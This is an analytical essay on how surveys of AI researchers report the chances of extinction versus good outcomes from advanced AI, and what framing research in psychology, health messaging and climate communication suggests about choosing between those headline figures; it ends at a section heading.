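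AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered $50 for taking part, and heard back from 15%. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so people worried about extinction had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. With more women, the middle would probably have been only slightly larger, because women make up about a tenth of the researchers contacted.

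### Why the medians do not add up

The 2019 medians in the table add up to 75%, as do the 2023 medians, even though each researcher's answers had to add up to 100%. The medians can total less than 100% because each is taken separately, and the researcher with the middle answer for one outcome may not have the middle answer for another.

Three invented researchers show how this works:

| | Good | Middle | Doom |
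|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Gus | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Hana | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Median | 15% | 35% | 10% |
| Mean | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The medians total 60% and the means 100%. Nobody in the group holds the view that the median row describes.

Subtracting the median probability of doom from 100% does give the median probability of avoiding doom. Fay, Gus and Hana put the chance of avoiding doom at 100%, 90% and 50%, so their median is 90%, which is 100% minus their median for doom. This is always true, because subtracting everyone's answer from 100% reverses their order and leaves the same person in the middle. So a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes means a median of 95% for avoiding them. But it provides almost no information about the median for a good outcome, which has to come from a separate question.

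The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in the 2016 survey to 10% in the 2022 survey, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times. The fall was the largest change in the answers, and anyone who followed only the probability of doom would have missed it.

The size of that change is uncertain. People tend to choose round numbers when asked for a probability, so a median often stays at 5%, 10% or 20% for years and then jumps to the next round number when a fairly small number of people change their minds. Medians can also stay the same when many answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the medians for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes did not change. AI Impacts invited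 researchers from four more venues in 2023, though those who had published in the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

A survey that publishes one figure for good outcomes and one for doom should also publish the means, or the share of people above some threshold. But a few people who are nearly certain of utopia can raise a mean a lot, which is probably why the 2023 mean for an extremely good outcome, 23%, was more than twice the median.

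### How the list of answers changes the numbers

The stated chance of a good outcome also depends on which other outcomes the survey lists. Psychologists have two closely related accounts of why.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory in 1994. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

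P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event more likely when its description is broken into parts, because the parts bring to mind possibilities that the general description does not. In one experiment, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

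In this theory, the chances people give an event and its complement still add up to 100% when they compare just those two. So restating a 10% chance of doom as a 90% chance of no doom should be consistent. The estimates can become inconsistent when someone divides "no doom" into several kinds of future.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related bias, partition dependence, in 2005. They suggested that people who face a list of possible outcomes start by giving each an equal share and then adjust too little towards what they believe. A simple version of the idea, for a list of n outcomes, is:

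stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 ÷ n)

Here w is the weight that the answer gives to an equal split across the options. Suppose Ivan believes that the chance of extinction is 2%, and w is 0.2. If the options are extinction and no extinction, the equal share is 50% and he will say 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%. If extinction is one of five outcomes, the equal share is 20% and he will say 5.6%, even though his belief is the same.

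The bias has less effect on probabilities close to the equal share. If Ivan believes the chance of flourishing is 45%, he will say 46% when he has two options and 40% when he has five. His doom figure doubles or halves depending on the format, while his good-outcome figure changes by about an eighth. This slightly favors the good-outcome figure, at least for people who think doom is unlikely and flourishing is not.

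The choice of outcomes listed in a survey can raise or lower the probability given to good ones. The AI Impacts list has two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one, so a respondent who split probability equally would give 40% to good and 40% to bad. If a survey offered "extremely good", "very good" and "fairly good" against a single "bad", an equal split would give 75% to good. A company could therefore get a favorable figure without asking a dishonest question. The five-worlds forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, which also use five categories, may have the same problem.

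The AI Impacts list may also inflate the probability people give to middling outcomes. Three of its five outcomes lie between the extremes, so a person with no opinion who split the probability equally would put 60% there. The researchers' average was 68%, which could come from people who expect middling futures, people who barely moved away from an equal split, or a mixture of confident optimists and confident pessimists who cancel out. The mixture is part of the explanation, because the replies range from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic.

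In *AI Impacts Survey*, his commentary on the 2023 results, Mowshowitz thinks middling or neutral outcomes should get very little probability. He calls it wise to be very uncertain but thinks that expecting such an outcome "makes little sense". If he is right, many of the researchers have not thought the question through. That may be so, since only about 10% reported having thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people learn more about a subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

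The survey cannot show how large the bias was, because AI Impacts gave everyone the same five outcomes. Measuring it would require giving a randomly chosen group of researchers a longer or shorter list.

### Asking about extinction directly

After the five-way question, each researcher also answered one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. Here are the results for all four:

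| Question | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way question, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the 41% to 51% in one place as people who gave at least 10%, and in another as people who gave more than 10%. "At least" must be right for the question about control, because the median answer was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had given more than 10%.

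The direct questions produced higher figures, as both theories predict. The five-way question asks people to divide 100% among extinction and four other futures, while a direct question groups those four together as everything else. Suppose someone gives extinction a support of 1, and gives the four other futures a combined support of 10 when listed separately but only 5 when grouped. The five-way answer is then 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, and the direct answer is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. These are close to the real means of 9% and 16.2%, but I chose the supports to fit, so the example shows only that the theory could account for the gap.

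Other differences between the questions could explain some or all of the gap:

- **The event.** The direct questions mention disempowerment, and the five-way question does not. A researcher who expects humans to lose control but live comfortably might call that "on balance bad", or even good.
- **The order.** The direct questions came at the end of the survey, after many researchers had rated how worrying various AI scenarios were.
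- **The arithmetic.** Answers to the five-way question have to add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. Nothing holds back a direct answer in this way.
- **The assumption.** Only the five-way question tells people to assume that HLMI will exist. For anyone who doubts that it will, this should push the five-way figure up, so it probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The answers to the question about control are the hardest to reconcile with the others. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction by AI from any cause, yet the median for the control question was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should not differ so consistently. Naming a specific cause probably raised the estimates by making extinction easier to imagine.

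An experiment with college graduates found a far larger effect. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave ordinary percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this matters much for its own survey, because someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for the median answer, but the difference between 5% and 1% is not settled.

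Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics who object to the framing of the survey's extinction question and think that speculation about the far future distracts from present harms such as discrimination. The objection to the framing is weaker against the five-way question, which gives extinction as an example of one outcome and flourishing as an example of another. The researchers also considered nearer harms. When AI Impacts asked about eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. Either harm could be part of a middle outcome.

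### Newer surveys ask mostly about doom

More recent AI surveys of other groups include little about good outcomes. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The survey had no question about the chance of a good outcome.

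Readers can't work out the chance of a good outcome from the group's median answer of 25%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. The median also doesn't show what AI researchers in general think, because the group is small and most of its members had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

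Later studies have used the direct question from 2023 more than the five-way one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used it to survey 241 AI models from 33 developers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Most of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the audience picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of typing a number, and their question added a condition about AI development going unimpeded.

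Sometimes a survey asks about several outcomes but the report mentions only one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed a 2025 survey of 421 forecasters, most of them recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Three-quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. The article calls the group "pretty 'doom-y'" on this basis and gives no figure for extremely good outcomes.

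A 2023 survey asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Twenty per cent were extremely optimistic and 52% somewhat optimistic, while 17% were pessimistic to some degree. These answers are compatible with a 5% chance of extinction, although they sound much more cheerful.

At the 2026 summit, the organisers asked participants which areas should get more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Work on making the future better averaged +0.51, and work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. The negative score for takeover work came almost entirely from people who expect advanced AI to take longer to arrive, and some participants may have read the question as a choice about how to divide a fixed budget. Even so, the group wanted more effort on making the future better, though its headline figure was a 25% chance of disaster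 and nobody had asked for the probability of a good outcome.

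## What experiments on gain and loss framing show

A speaker who puts doom at 25% and a good outcome at 75% can report either number. Psychologists have studied this kind of wording choice for more than forty years, mostly with questions about diseases, operations and money. They have found that wording often changes how people rate something or which option they pick. The evidence that it changes what people do afterward is much weaker.

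### Loss aversion

In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) use a bet to illustrate loss aversion, people's tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Most of the undergraduates they asked refused to stake $10 on a fair coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

A student like that weighs losses about three times as heavily as gains. Suppose she accepts Amodei's figures and thinks the good outcome would be as large a gain as the bad one would be a loss. The 75% chance of a good outcome counts for 0.75, and the 25% chance of a bad one counts for 0.25 × 3, which is also 0.75. AI therefore looks like an even bet to her, while someone without loss aversion would give the good outcome three times the weight of the bad one.

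Someone who hears either probability gets the same result, as long as she works out the other one. So loss aversion is a reason to expect doom to weigh heavily with anyone who considers both outcomes, but it doesn't imply that a headline giving the probability of doom will move people more than one giving the probability of a good outcome. It would do so only if it changed which outcome people think about or what they compare it with.

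People judge gains and losses from a reference point, often the way things are now. "A 25% chance of catastrophe" presents catastrophe as a loss compared with today's world, while "a 75% chance that we survive" presents survival as a gain compared with catastrophe.

Mellers and Yin (2023) found in *Reference Point Theory* that people who feel good about their reference point are frequently loss averse, while people who feel bad about it are often gain seeking. If that carries over to AI, someone with an incurable illness might care more about the chance that AI finds a treatment than about the chance that it makes the world worse.

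Kahneman and Tversky also think that people distort probabilities. They give low probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little, so a 5% chance of doom should feel like more than 5%, and a 95% chance of avoiding it should feel like less than 95%. Reactions to very low probabilities are unpredictable, because people either grossly exaggerate them or ignore them. A P(doom) of 0.01% could therefore alarm one listener and seem like zero to another.

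### Three kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998) that much of the confusion in framing research came from treating three different kinds of framing as one.

In attribute framing, the wording describes one feature of one thing. For example, *Framing Effects*, a reference entry by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, reports that people rate ground beef more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". In risky choice framing, people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, and the wording presents both as gains or both as losses. In goal framing, a message urges people to do something, such as wear a seat belt, by describing either the benefits of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it.

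| Kind of framing | Usual result | How it could appear in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | People rate the thing more highly when the wording is positive | "A 10% chance of doom" or "a 90% chance of no doom" |
| Risky choice | People prefer the sure thing when the wording is about gains and the gamble when it is about losses | A choice between slow and fast AI development, described by lives saved or by lives lost |
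| Goal | Small differences that vary with the action | "If we fund safety work, we are more likely to flourish" or "if we don't, we are more likely to die out" |

The first two kinds are equivalence framing, which describes the same fact in positive or negative terms. Goal framing doesn't always do this, because the benefits of wearing a seat belt and the costs of not wearing one may be different facts.

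A headline figure is closest to attribute framing. It describes one thing, the arrival of advanced AI, with a single probability, and it includes no options or call to action. It becomes goal framing when a campaigner adds "so support this law", and risky choice framing when someone uses it to compare policies.

The three kinds of framing differ in how dependable they are. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2001), in *How positive and negative frames influence the decisions of persons*, tested all three on people in the United States and Australia. Attribute and risky choice framing had strong and almost identical effects in both countries, while goal framing had a significant effect only on the Americans. A good-outcome headline is an example of attribute framing, which is dependable but changes how people rate the thing described. The claim that the headline would motivate the public is a claim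 about goal framing, the least dependable of the three.

### Six hundred lives

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would be expected to kill 600 people. The first group, of 152, chose between two programmes:

- 200 people will be saved;
- there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

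In the first group, 72% chose the sure option, which would save 200 of the 600 people. A second group of 155 had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option, though the outcomes were the same.

Kahneman and Tversky attribute the reversal to a change in reference point. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, people compare them with all 600 dying, so 200 survivors are a gain they would rather secure than gamble. Describing the same outcomes as deaths makes people compare them with nobody dying, so 400 deaths are a loss they will gamble to avoid.

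The effect has survived large replications. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 psychological experiments on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. The disease problem was one of the ten that held up consistently, though the effect was distinctly smaller than in the original study. According to FORRT's page on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which tracks attempts to repeat the study, another team found the effect in 2021 whether the disease was real or hypothetical.

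The framing effect was smaller in a recent version of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) had each participant answer both the gain and loss wordings, one after the other. The sure option was chosen by 71% with the gain wording and 55% with the loss wording, a gap of 16 points compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 50. Only about a fifth of the participants changed their answer with the wording. The 16-point gap is likely to be a low estimate, because seeing both wordings probably helped people to be consistent, and the figures cover only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question.

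Some psychologists think the original wording is unfair because the sure option doesn't say what happens to the other 400 people, while the gamble accounts for everyone. When Anton Kühberger described the sure option in full, as 200 saved and 400 not saved, the framing effect disappeared. Another objection is that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this reading explains much of the framing effect, because the effect also appears in gambles for money, where nobody would read a sure $500 as a minimum.

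If Kühberger's result also applies to forecasts about AI, the simplest way to guard against framing effects is to give the probabilities of both a good and a bad outcome. Amodei gave both on stage, and his statement became one-sided only when other people shortened it.

The disease problem also complicates the idea that talk of losses makes people careful. Suppose 600 patients have a disease that AI might cure. A cautious research programme will save 200 of them, and a reckless one has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that describing the outcomes in terms of deaths would push people towards the reckless programme. An AI company that talks about the people who will die if it slows down is also using a loss frame.

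Most doom figures are low probabilities, and in prospect theory people facing a small chance of a severe loss usually become cautious, which is why they buy insurance. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that doom figures make people reckless. McKenzie and colleagues add that the framing effect changes when people see percentages instead of numbers of lives, and headline figures are nearly always percentages.

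### Surgery by survival and by death

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the probability of being alive after each treatment, and others read the probability of being dead.

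Surgery is riskier than radiation at first but better later. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, when the figures described survival rather than death. *Puzzle*, a teaching page about the study, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read that 90% of surgical patients survive the first month, while 50% chose it when they read that 10% die in the first month.

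The physicians' answers are the most relevant to AI because they suggest that expertise does little to protect people from framing effects. A minister's scientific advisers could react to "90% safe" and "10% fatal" as differently as the public would, even though they could easily work out that the two figures are equivalent.

McNeil and colleagues also found more support for surgery when they named the treatments instead of leaving them anonymous, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at various dates. Life expectancy is an average, like MacAskill's figure for the value of the future if humanity survives. It makes a treatment with early deaths and long survivals look better than the chances at each date do, because an average doesn't show the early deaths separately. Giving the expected value of a future with AI could unintentionally hide a substantial risk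 of extinction in the same way.

### Messages about health

In an early experiment on goal framing in 1987, the psychologists Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken gave young women pamphlets about examining their breasts for lumps. The pamphlet about the negative consequences of not doing so persuaded them more than the one about the benefits of doing so.

Later researchers used the disease problem to try to predict when each kind of message would work. Preventing illness, for instance by using sunscreen, feels safe, so gain-framed messages should work better. Looking for illness feels risky because you might find it, so loss-framed messages should work better.

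Hundreds of studies have tested gain and loss framing, and several reviews have pooled them. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) covered messages that encourage people to get checked for illness. An earlier review of prevention messages found small effects, and Latimer, Salovey and Rothman responded to it in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*. *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Gallagher and Updegraff, 2012) pooled 94 studies and analyzed behavior separately from attitudes and intentions. Other reviews cover vaccination (*The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination*, 2012) and physical activity among adults who exercise little (*The effects of gain-loss framed message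 on physical activity attitudes*, 2026).

| Action urged | What the studies measured | Studies | People | Difference, as a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease prevention (earlier review) | Persuasion overall | 93 | 21,656 | 0.03 in favor of gain frames |
| Disease detection (O'Keefe and Jensen) | Persuasion overall | 53 | 9,145 | 0.04 in favor of loss frames |
| Disease prevention (Gallagher and Updegraff) | Behaviour | Some of the 94 | | 0.075 in favor of gain frames |
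| Vaccination | Persuasion overall | 32 | 11,814 | No significant difference |
| Physical activity | Intentions | 8 | 937 | About 0.05 in favor of gain frames, could be zero |
| Physical activity | Behaviour | 8 | 1,110 | About 0.07 in favor of gain frames, could be zero |

A correlation of 0 would mean that the wording made no difference. Suppose researchers give each of two messages to 100 people, and half of all 200 take the advice. A correlation of 0.03 would then mean that about 52 people took the advice after the better message and 48 after the worse one. A correlation of 0.075 would mean about 54 and 46. The second gap could be worth having in a national campaign that costs the same either way, but it would be too small to notice in a roomful of people.

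Gallagher and Updegraff first published 0.083 for prevention behaviour and later corrected it to 0.075. The physical activity review gives its results in standard deviations, 0.10 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour, which the table converts. After conversion, the two reviews' behaviour figures are almost identical. The newer review has too few participants to rule out no effect, so it doesn't overturn the older finding or add much to it. It found a larger advantage for gain frames, 0.39 standard deviations, among people from the general population, but results for one subgroup in a small set of studies often fail to replicate.

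Gallagher and Updegraff found that gain-framed messages were slightly better than loss-framed ones at changing prevention behaviour, but found no difference for attitudes or intentions. This is surprising, because one would expect a message to change people's minds before their habits. Perhaps the wording affects people without their noticing, or perhaps the studies that measured behaviour differed in other ways from those that measured attitudes. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reviewed 19 studies and found no clear effect of gain or loss wording on attitudes or intentions, and too few studies to judge its effect on behaviour.

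### How much health research can support in the AI debate

Supporters of positive visions who cite research on exercise and smoking are roughly right about the direction of the effect, since Gallagher and Updegraff found an advantage for gain frames on both topics. But the advantage is small, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that it carries over to a headline figure.

A headline figure mostly affects beliefs and attitudes, where Gallagher and Updegraff found no effect of framing. It also recommends no action. A message about smoking compares the benefits of quitting with the harms of continuing, so the reader knows what to do. Someone who hears "a 60% chance of flourishing" could take it as a reason to fund safety research, invest in AI companies or do nothing.

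People who act on health messages also get most of the benefit themselves, as when someone stops smoking and cuts their risk of cancer. Writing to a politician about AI barely changes the writer's own chance of dying in a catastrophe, so people need another motive to do it, such as duty or the company of others who care. None of the reviews above included tests of messages about that kind of action.

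The correlations behind the theory about prevention and detection are small, at 0.03 to 0.08 for prevention and 0.04 for detection, so supporters of AI safety work would do better to choose whichever message is clearer. If they applied the theory strictly, they would, oddly, talk about benefits when promoting safety research, because it is like prevention, and about losses when promoting tests for dangerous abilities, because testing is like looking for a lump.

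These results don't give much support to reporting the probability of doom either. The best result for loss frames in the table is the 0.04 for detection. A forum writer who cites loss aversion to show that fear motivates people has to explain why the studies of actual persuasion found almost no advantage for warnings.

### What a choice of words gives away

Many psychologists have treated framing effects as mistakes, since people respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes. Sher and McKenzie think some of these responses are sensible. People choose their words for reasons, so a listener can learn something from the choice beyond the facts stated.

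McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson proposed in 2003 that speakers tend to describe a proportion by whichever part is larger than they would normally expect, and that listeners know this, at least implicitly. For example, if a waiter calls a glass half empty, it was probably full earlier. *Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes experiments that tested both claims.

In a test of speakers, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had five black sides and one white. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice so that unlikely results came up often. Three blacks in six rolls is more than expected from a die with one black side and fewer than expected from a die with five. When that result came up, 83% of the people with one black side described it by the number of blacks, compared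 with 36% of the people with five.

In a test of listeners, participants received a full glass of water and an empty one, with instructions to pour some water across and put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. Both glasses were then at the same level, but people who had heard "half-empty" more often chose the glass that had started full. Follow-up questions showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

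Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. Sher and McKenzie described a research team as either brilliant or hopeless, but gave the same rate of successful projects in both descriptions. People reporting on the team to a manager were much more likely to mention its successes if they had read that it was brilliant. So a manager who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team, even though the number alone would not justify it.

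Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is hopeful or worried about AI. Hopeful speakers lead with the good figure 80% of the time, and worried ones 40% of the time. Then:

chance that the speaker is hopeful, if the good figure comes first = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

chance that the speaker is hopeful, if the doom figure comes first = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

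A listener who ignored the wording would be throwing away evidence.

Many ordinary people seem to think it makes sense to be influenced by framing. McKenzie and colleagues described a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick, and showed participants a pie chart to make clear that the two were equivalent. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's best interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. Reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference.

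Leakage has been harder to establish for choices like the disease problem. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people read a full description of the two programmes, said which they preferred, and then described them to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described that option by the lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So speakers' wording can reveal their preferences. But the original problem frames both options the same way, and nobody has shown why using "saved" for both should be a hint to take the sure one.

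### The developer and the critic

Suppose a developer and a critic both put the chance of doom at 25% and the chance of a good outcome at 75%, with nothing in between. The developer tells one audience there is a 75% chance of a good outcome, and the critic tells another there is a 25% chance of doom.

The two audiences now know the same probabilities, but they can reasonably draw different conclusions about the speakers. The critic's wording suggests that she finds 25% high compared with what she considers normal, perhaps the risk people accept from aircraft or power stations. The developer's wording suggests that he finds 75% high, perhaps because he is used to gloomier forecasts. Listeners can also take his wording as a mild recommendation to go ahead and her wording as a recommendation to stop. Those who leave his talk more relaxed than they would have left hers have not necessarily made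 a mistake.

Listeners can misread a speaker's choice of frame if they forget who is speaking. A developer who wants to sell AI would probably lead with the probability of a good outcome whatever he considered normal, and a critic would probably lead with the probability of doom. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people in total, in which framing consistently had less effect when the speaker and listener were competing than when they were cooperating. People who see the developer as a salesman should likewise give less weight to his choice of words.

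Ghasemi and colleagues also reduced the speaker's freedom to choose the wording. This should have weakened the effect too, because wording the speaker didn't choose reveals nothing about the speaker, but it did so only sometimes. Interviewers usually ask for P(doom), as VandeHei asked Amodei, so the doom framing often reveals more about the interviewer than about the person who answers. Listeners may not allow for that. By the same reasoning, an unprompted good-outcome figure reveals more about the speaker than a requested doom figure. If everyone adopted the good-outcome figure as the standard headline, leading with it would gradually stop revealing anything.

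The words around a number also affect how people interpret it. In *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, Flugstad and Windschitl (2003) had people read a doctor's estimate of how a hypothetical operation would go. Everyone saw the same probability, but those given positive reasons for it were more optimistic than those given negative ones. TechRadar printed Amodei's 75% and then compared AI to a car that may explode, which might leave readers about as worried as if it had printed only the 25%.

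Sher and McKenzie claim that leakage justifies the direction in which people shift, but not that people shift by the right amount. An audience can be right to think that the developer is more hopeful than the critic and still become far too hopeful itself.

### When the two figures are different facts

Nearly all the experiments on attribute and risky choice framing compare equivalent descriptions, such as 90% of patients surviving and 10% dying. If some AI outcomes are neither good nor doom, the probability of doom doesn't determine the probability of a good outcome.

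Dev expects mostly middle outcomes. If he changed "a 10% chance of doom" to "a 90% chance of no doom", then going by the experiments, people would feel somewhat better about AI. If he changed it to "a 20% chance of a good outcome", the low number could easily frighten people more than the original, despite the positive wording.

If audiences reacted differently to a doom figure and a good-outcome figure, we could not attribute the difference to framing alone. Part of it might come from the wording, part from the new information in the good-outcome figure, and part from what listeners wrongly infer about futures that are neither doom nor good. The surgery study doesn't help separate these effects, because its only outcomes were survival and death.

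### Making AI look better

People usually rate a thing more highly when it is described in positive terms, as when the survival figures made surgery more attractive. "A 75% chance that AI goes really well" describes AI, so this framing may lead people to rate AI more highly.

In an experiment on research funding, a situation close to that of an AI company, participants played supervisors setting a budget for a research and development team. They gave the team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. If the public reacts the same way to forecasts about AI, headlines that give the probability of a good outcome would make people more willing to fund the companies that build it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would also want to spend more on making AI safe, and people who think AI will probably go well might see less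 need to.

Reporting the probability of doom should make AI look worse. That might raise support for restricting AI, but not necessarily for safety research, since a person who thinks badly of a technology may just want less of it.

Speakers who want support for safety work could instead describe that work in positive terms. "This programme would prevent half of the disasters we expect" frames the programme as a gain but still presents AI as dangerous. "This programme would raise the chance of a good future from 60% to 70%" also credits the programme with a gain, and it includes the hopeful figure that supporters of positive visions want. Both sentences need an estimate of what the programme would achieve, which is harder to produce than a guess about the future of the world because other people can check it.

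## Hopeful and alarming messages about climate change and AI

Climate change is the closest case to AI in which researchers have tested hopeful and alarming messages. It threatens everyone, its worst effects are uncertain and mostly in the future, and one person's efforts barely change the result. But people who worry about the climate know some things they can do, such as flying less, and there is no such list for AI. Climate change also offers nothing like the cures and wealth that AI might bring, so a hopeful climate message usually describes avoiding a disaster. That makes it closer to "a 90% chance of no doom" than to "a 60% chance of flourishing".

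A message can change what people believe, which policies they support, and what they do when acting takes time, money or effort. These do not always change together. Several of the experiments measured only what people said they intended to do, which required no sacrifice.

### Hope and complacency

People tend to dislike uncertainty, so an uncertain forecast may give them a reason to do nothing. *The future that may (or may not) come* (Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments, with 88 and 120 people, that varied how uncertain a climate forecast was and whether it emphasised possible losses or the chance of avoiding them. More uncertainty weakened people's intentions to act when the forecast emphasised losses, but strengthened them when it emphasised the chance of avoiding losses. The second experiment traced these effects to people's sense that they could make a difference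 (efficacy).

This result seems to favor restating P(doom) in positive terms, since P(doom) is one of the most uncertain forecasts. But if the 120 people in the second experiment were spread evenly over the four combinations, only 30 people read each one, and an experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only very large effects.

A larger experiment found that good news made people complacent. In 2014 the world's carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. To test whether such news motivates people, Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message left people feeling less at risk, less distressed and less motivated than the pessimistic one did. It also didn't make them feel more able to make a difference, which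 was the main reason to expect it to motivate them.

Hornsey and Fielding had earlier surveyed 574 people about their feelings and found that negative emotions correlated with motivation much more strongly than hope did. That is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already care about the climate may be more upset about it.

The two sets of results may be compatible. People who saw Morton's positive forecast read that the losses might not happen, which left them with something to do. People who saw Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message read that others were already reducing the danger, which suggested that the work was going well without them. "A 75% chance that AI goes really well" could give either impression. Adding what the 75% depends on, such as governments passing certain laws, would probably make the first more likely.

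Alarming messages seem to raise people's sense of risk. In an experiment summarised in Faunalytics' *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals*, people who read a climate article with a pessimistic ending rated the risk higher, and found the article more emotionally intense, than people who read one with an optimistic ending.

### Changing the reason to act

Reporting the chance of flourishing instead of the chance of doom gives people a different reason to care about AI. Climate campaigners have considered a similar change, emphasising new jobs, better health or stronger communities instead of preventing disaster. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this approach in two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Each participant read a text that justified climate policy by lower climate risk, economic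 gains, stronger communities or better health. The researchers then measured participants' support for policies, intentions to change their own behaviour, and willingness to act as citizens on environmental issues.

None of the alternative reasons had a consistent effect on any of the three. Some advocates had hoped new reasons would win over people who do not think climate change is serious. The largest effects on policy support in that group were negative, though not statistically significant. Bernauer and McGrath deliberately copied parts of an earlier study that had found such reasons effective, but did not replicate its results.

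They suspect that people have already heard so many arguments about the climate that one more paragraph makes little difference. Framing may still influence people who know little about a subject or have no firm opinion. If so, reporting the probability of a good AI outcome would mostly influence undecided people, and there are probably fewer of them since Coxon's resignation made the risk front-page news.

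Bernauer and McGrath advise policymakers to keep climate risk as their main argument, because attention and money are limited and an unproven argument could displace an established one. The same reasoning gives some support to continuing to report P(doom), which already has the public's attention. It is a reason to want evidence before switching, but it does not show that reporting P(doom) works.

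### Sharing news and planting trees

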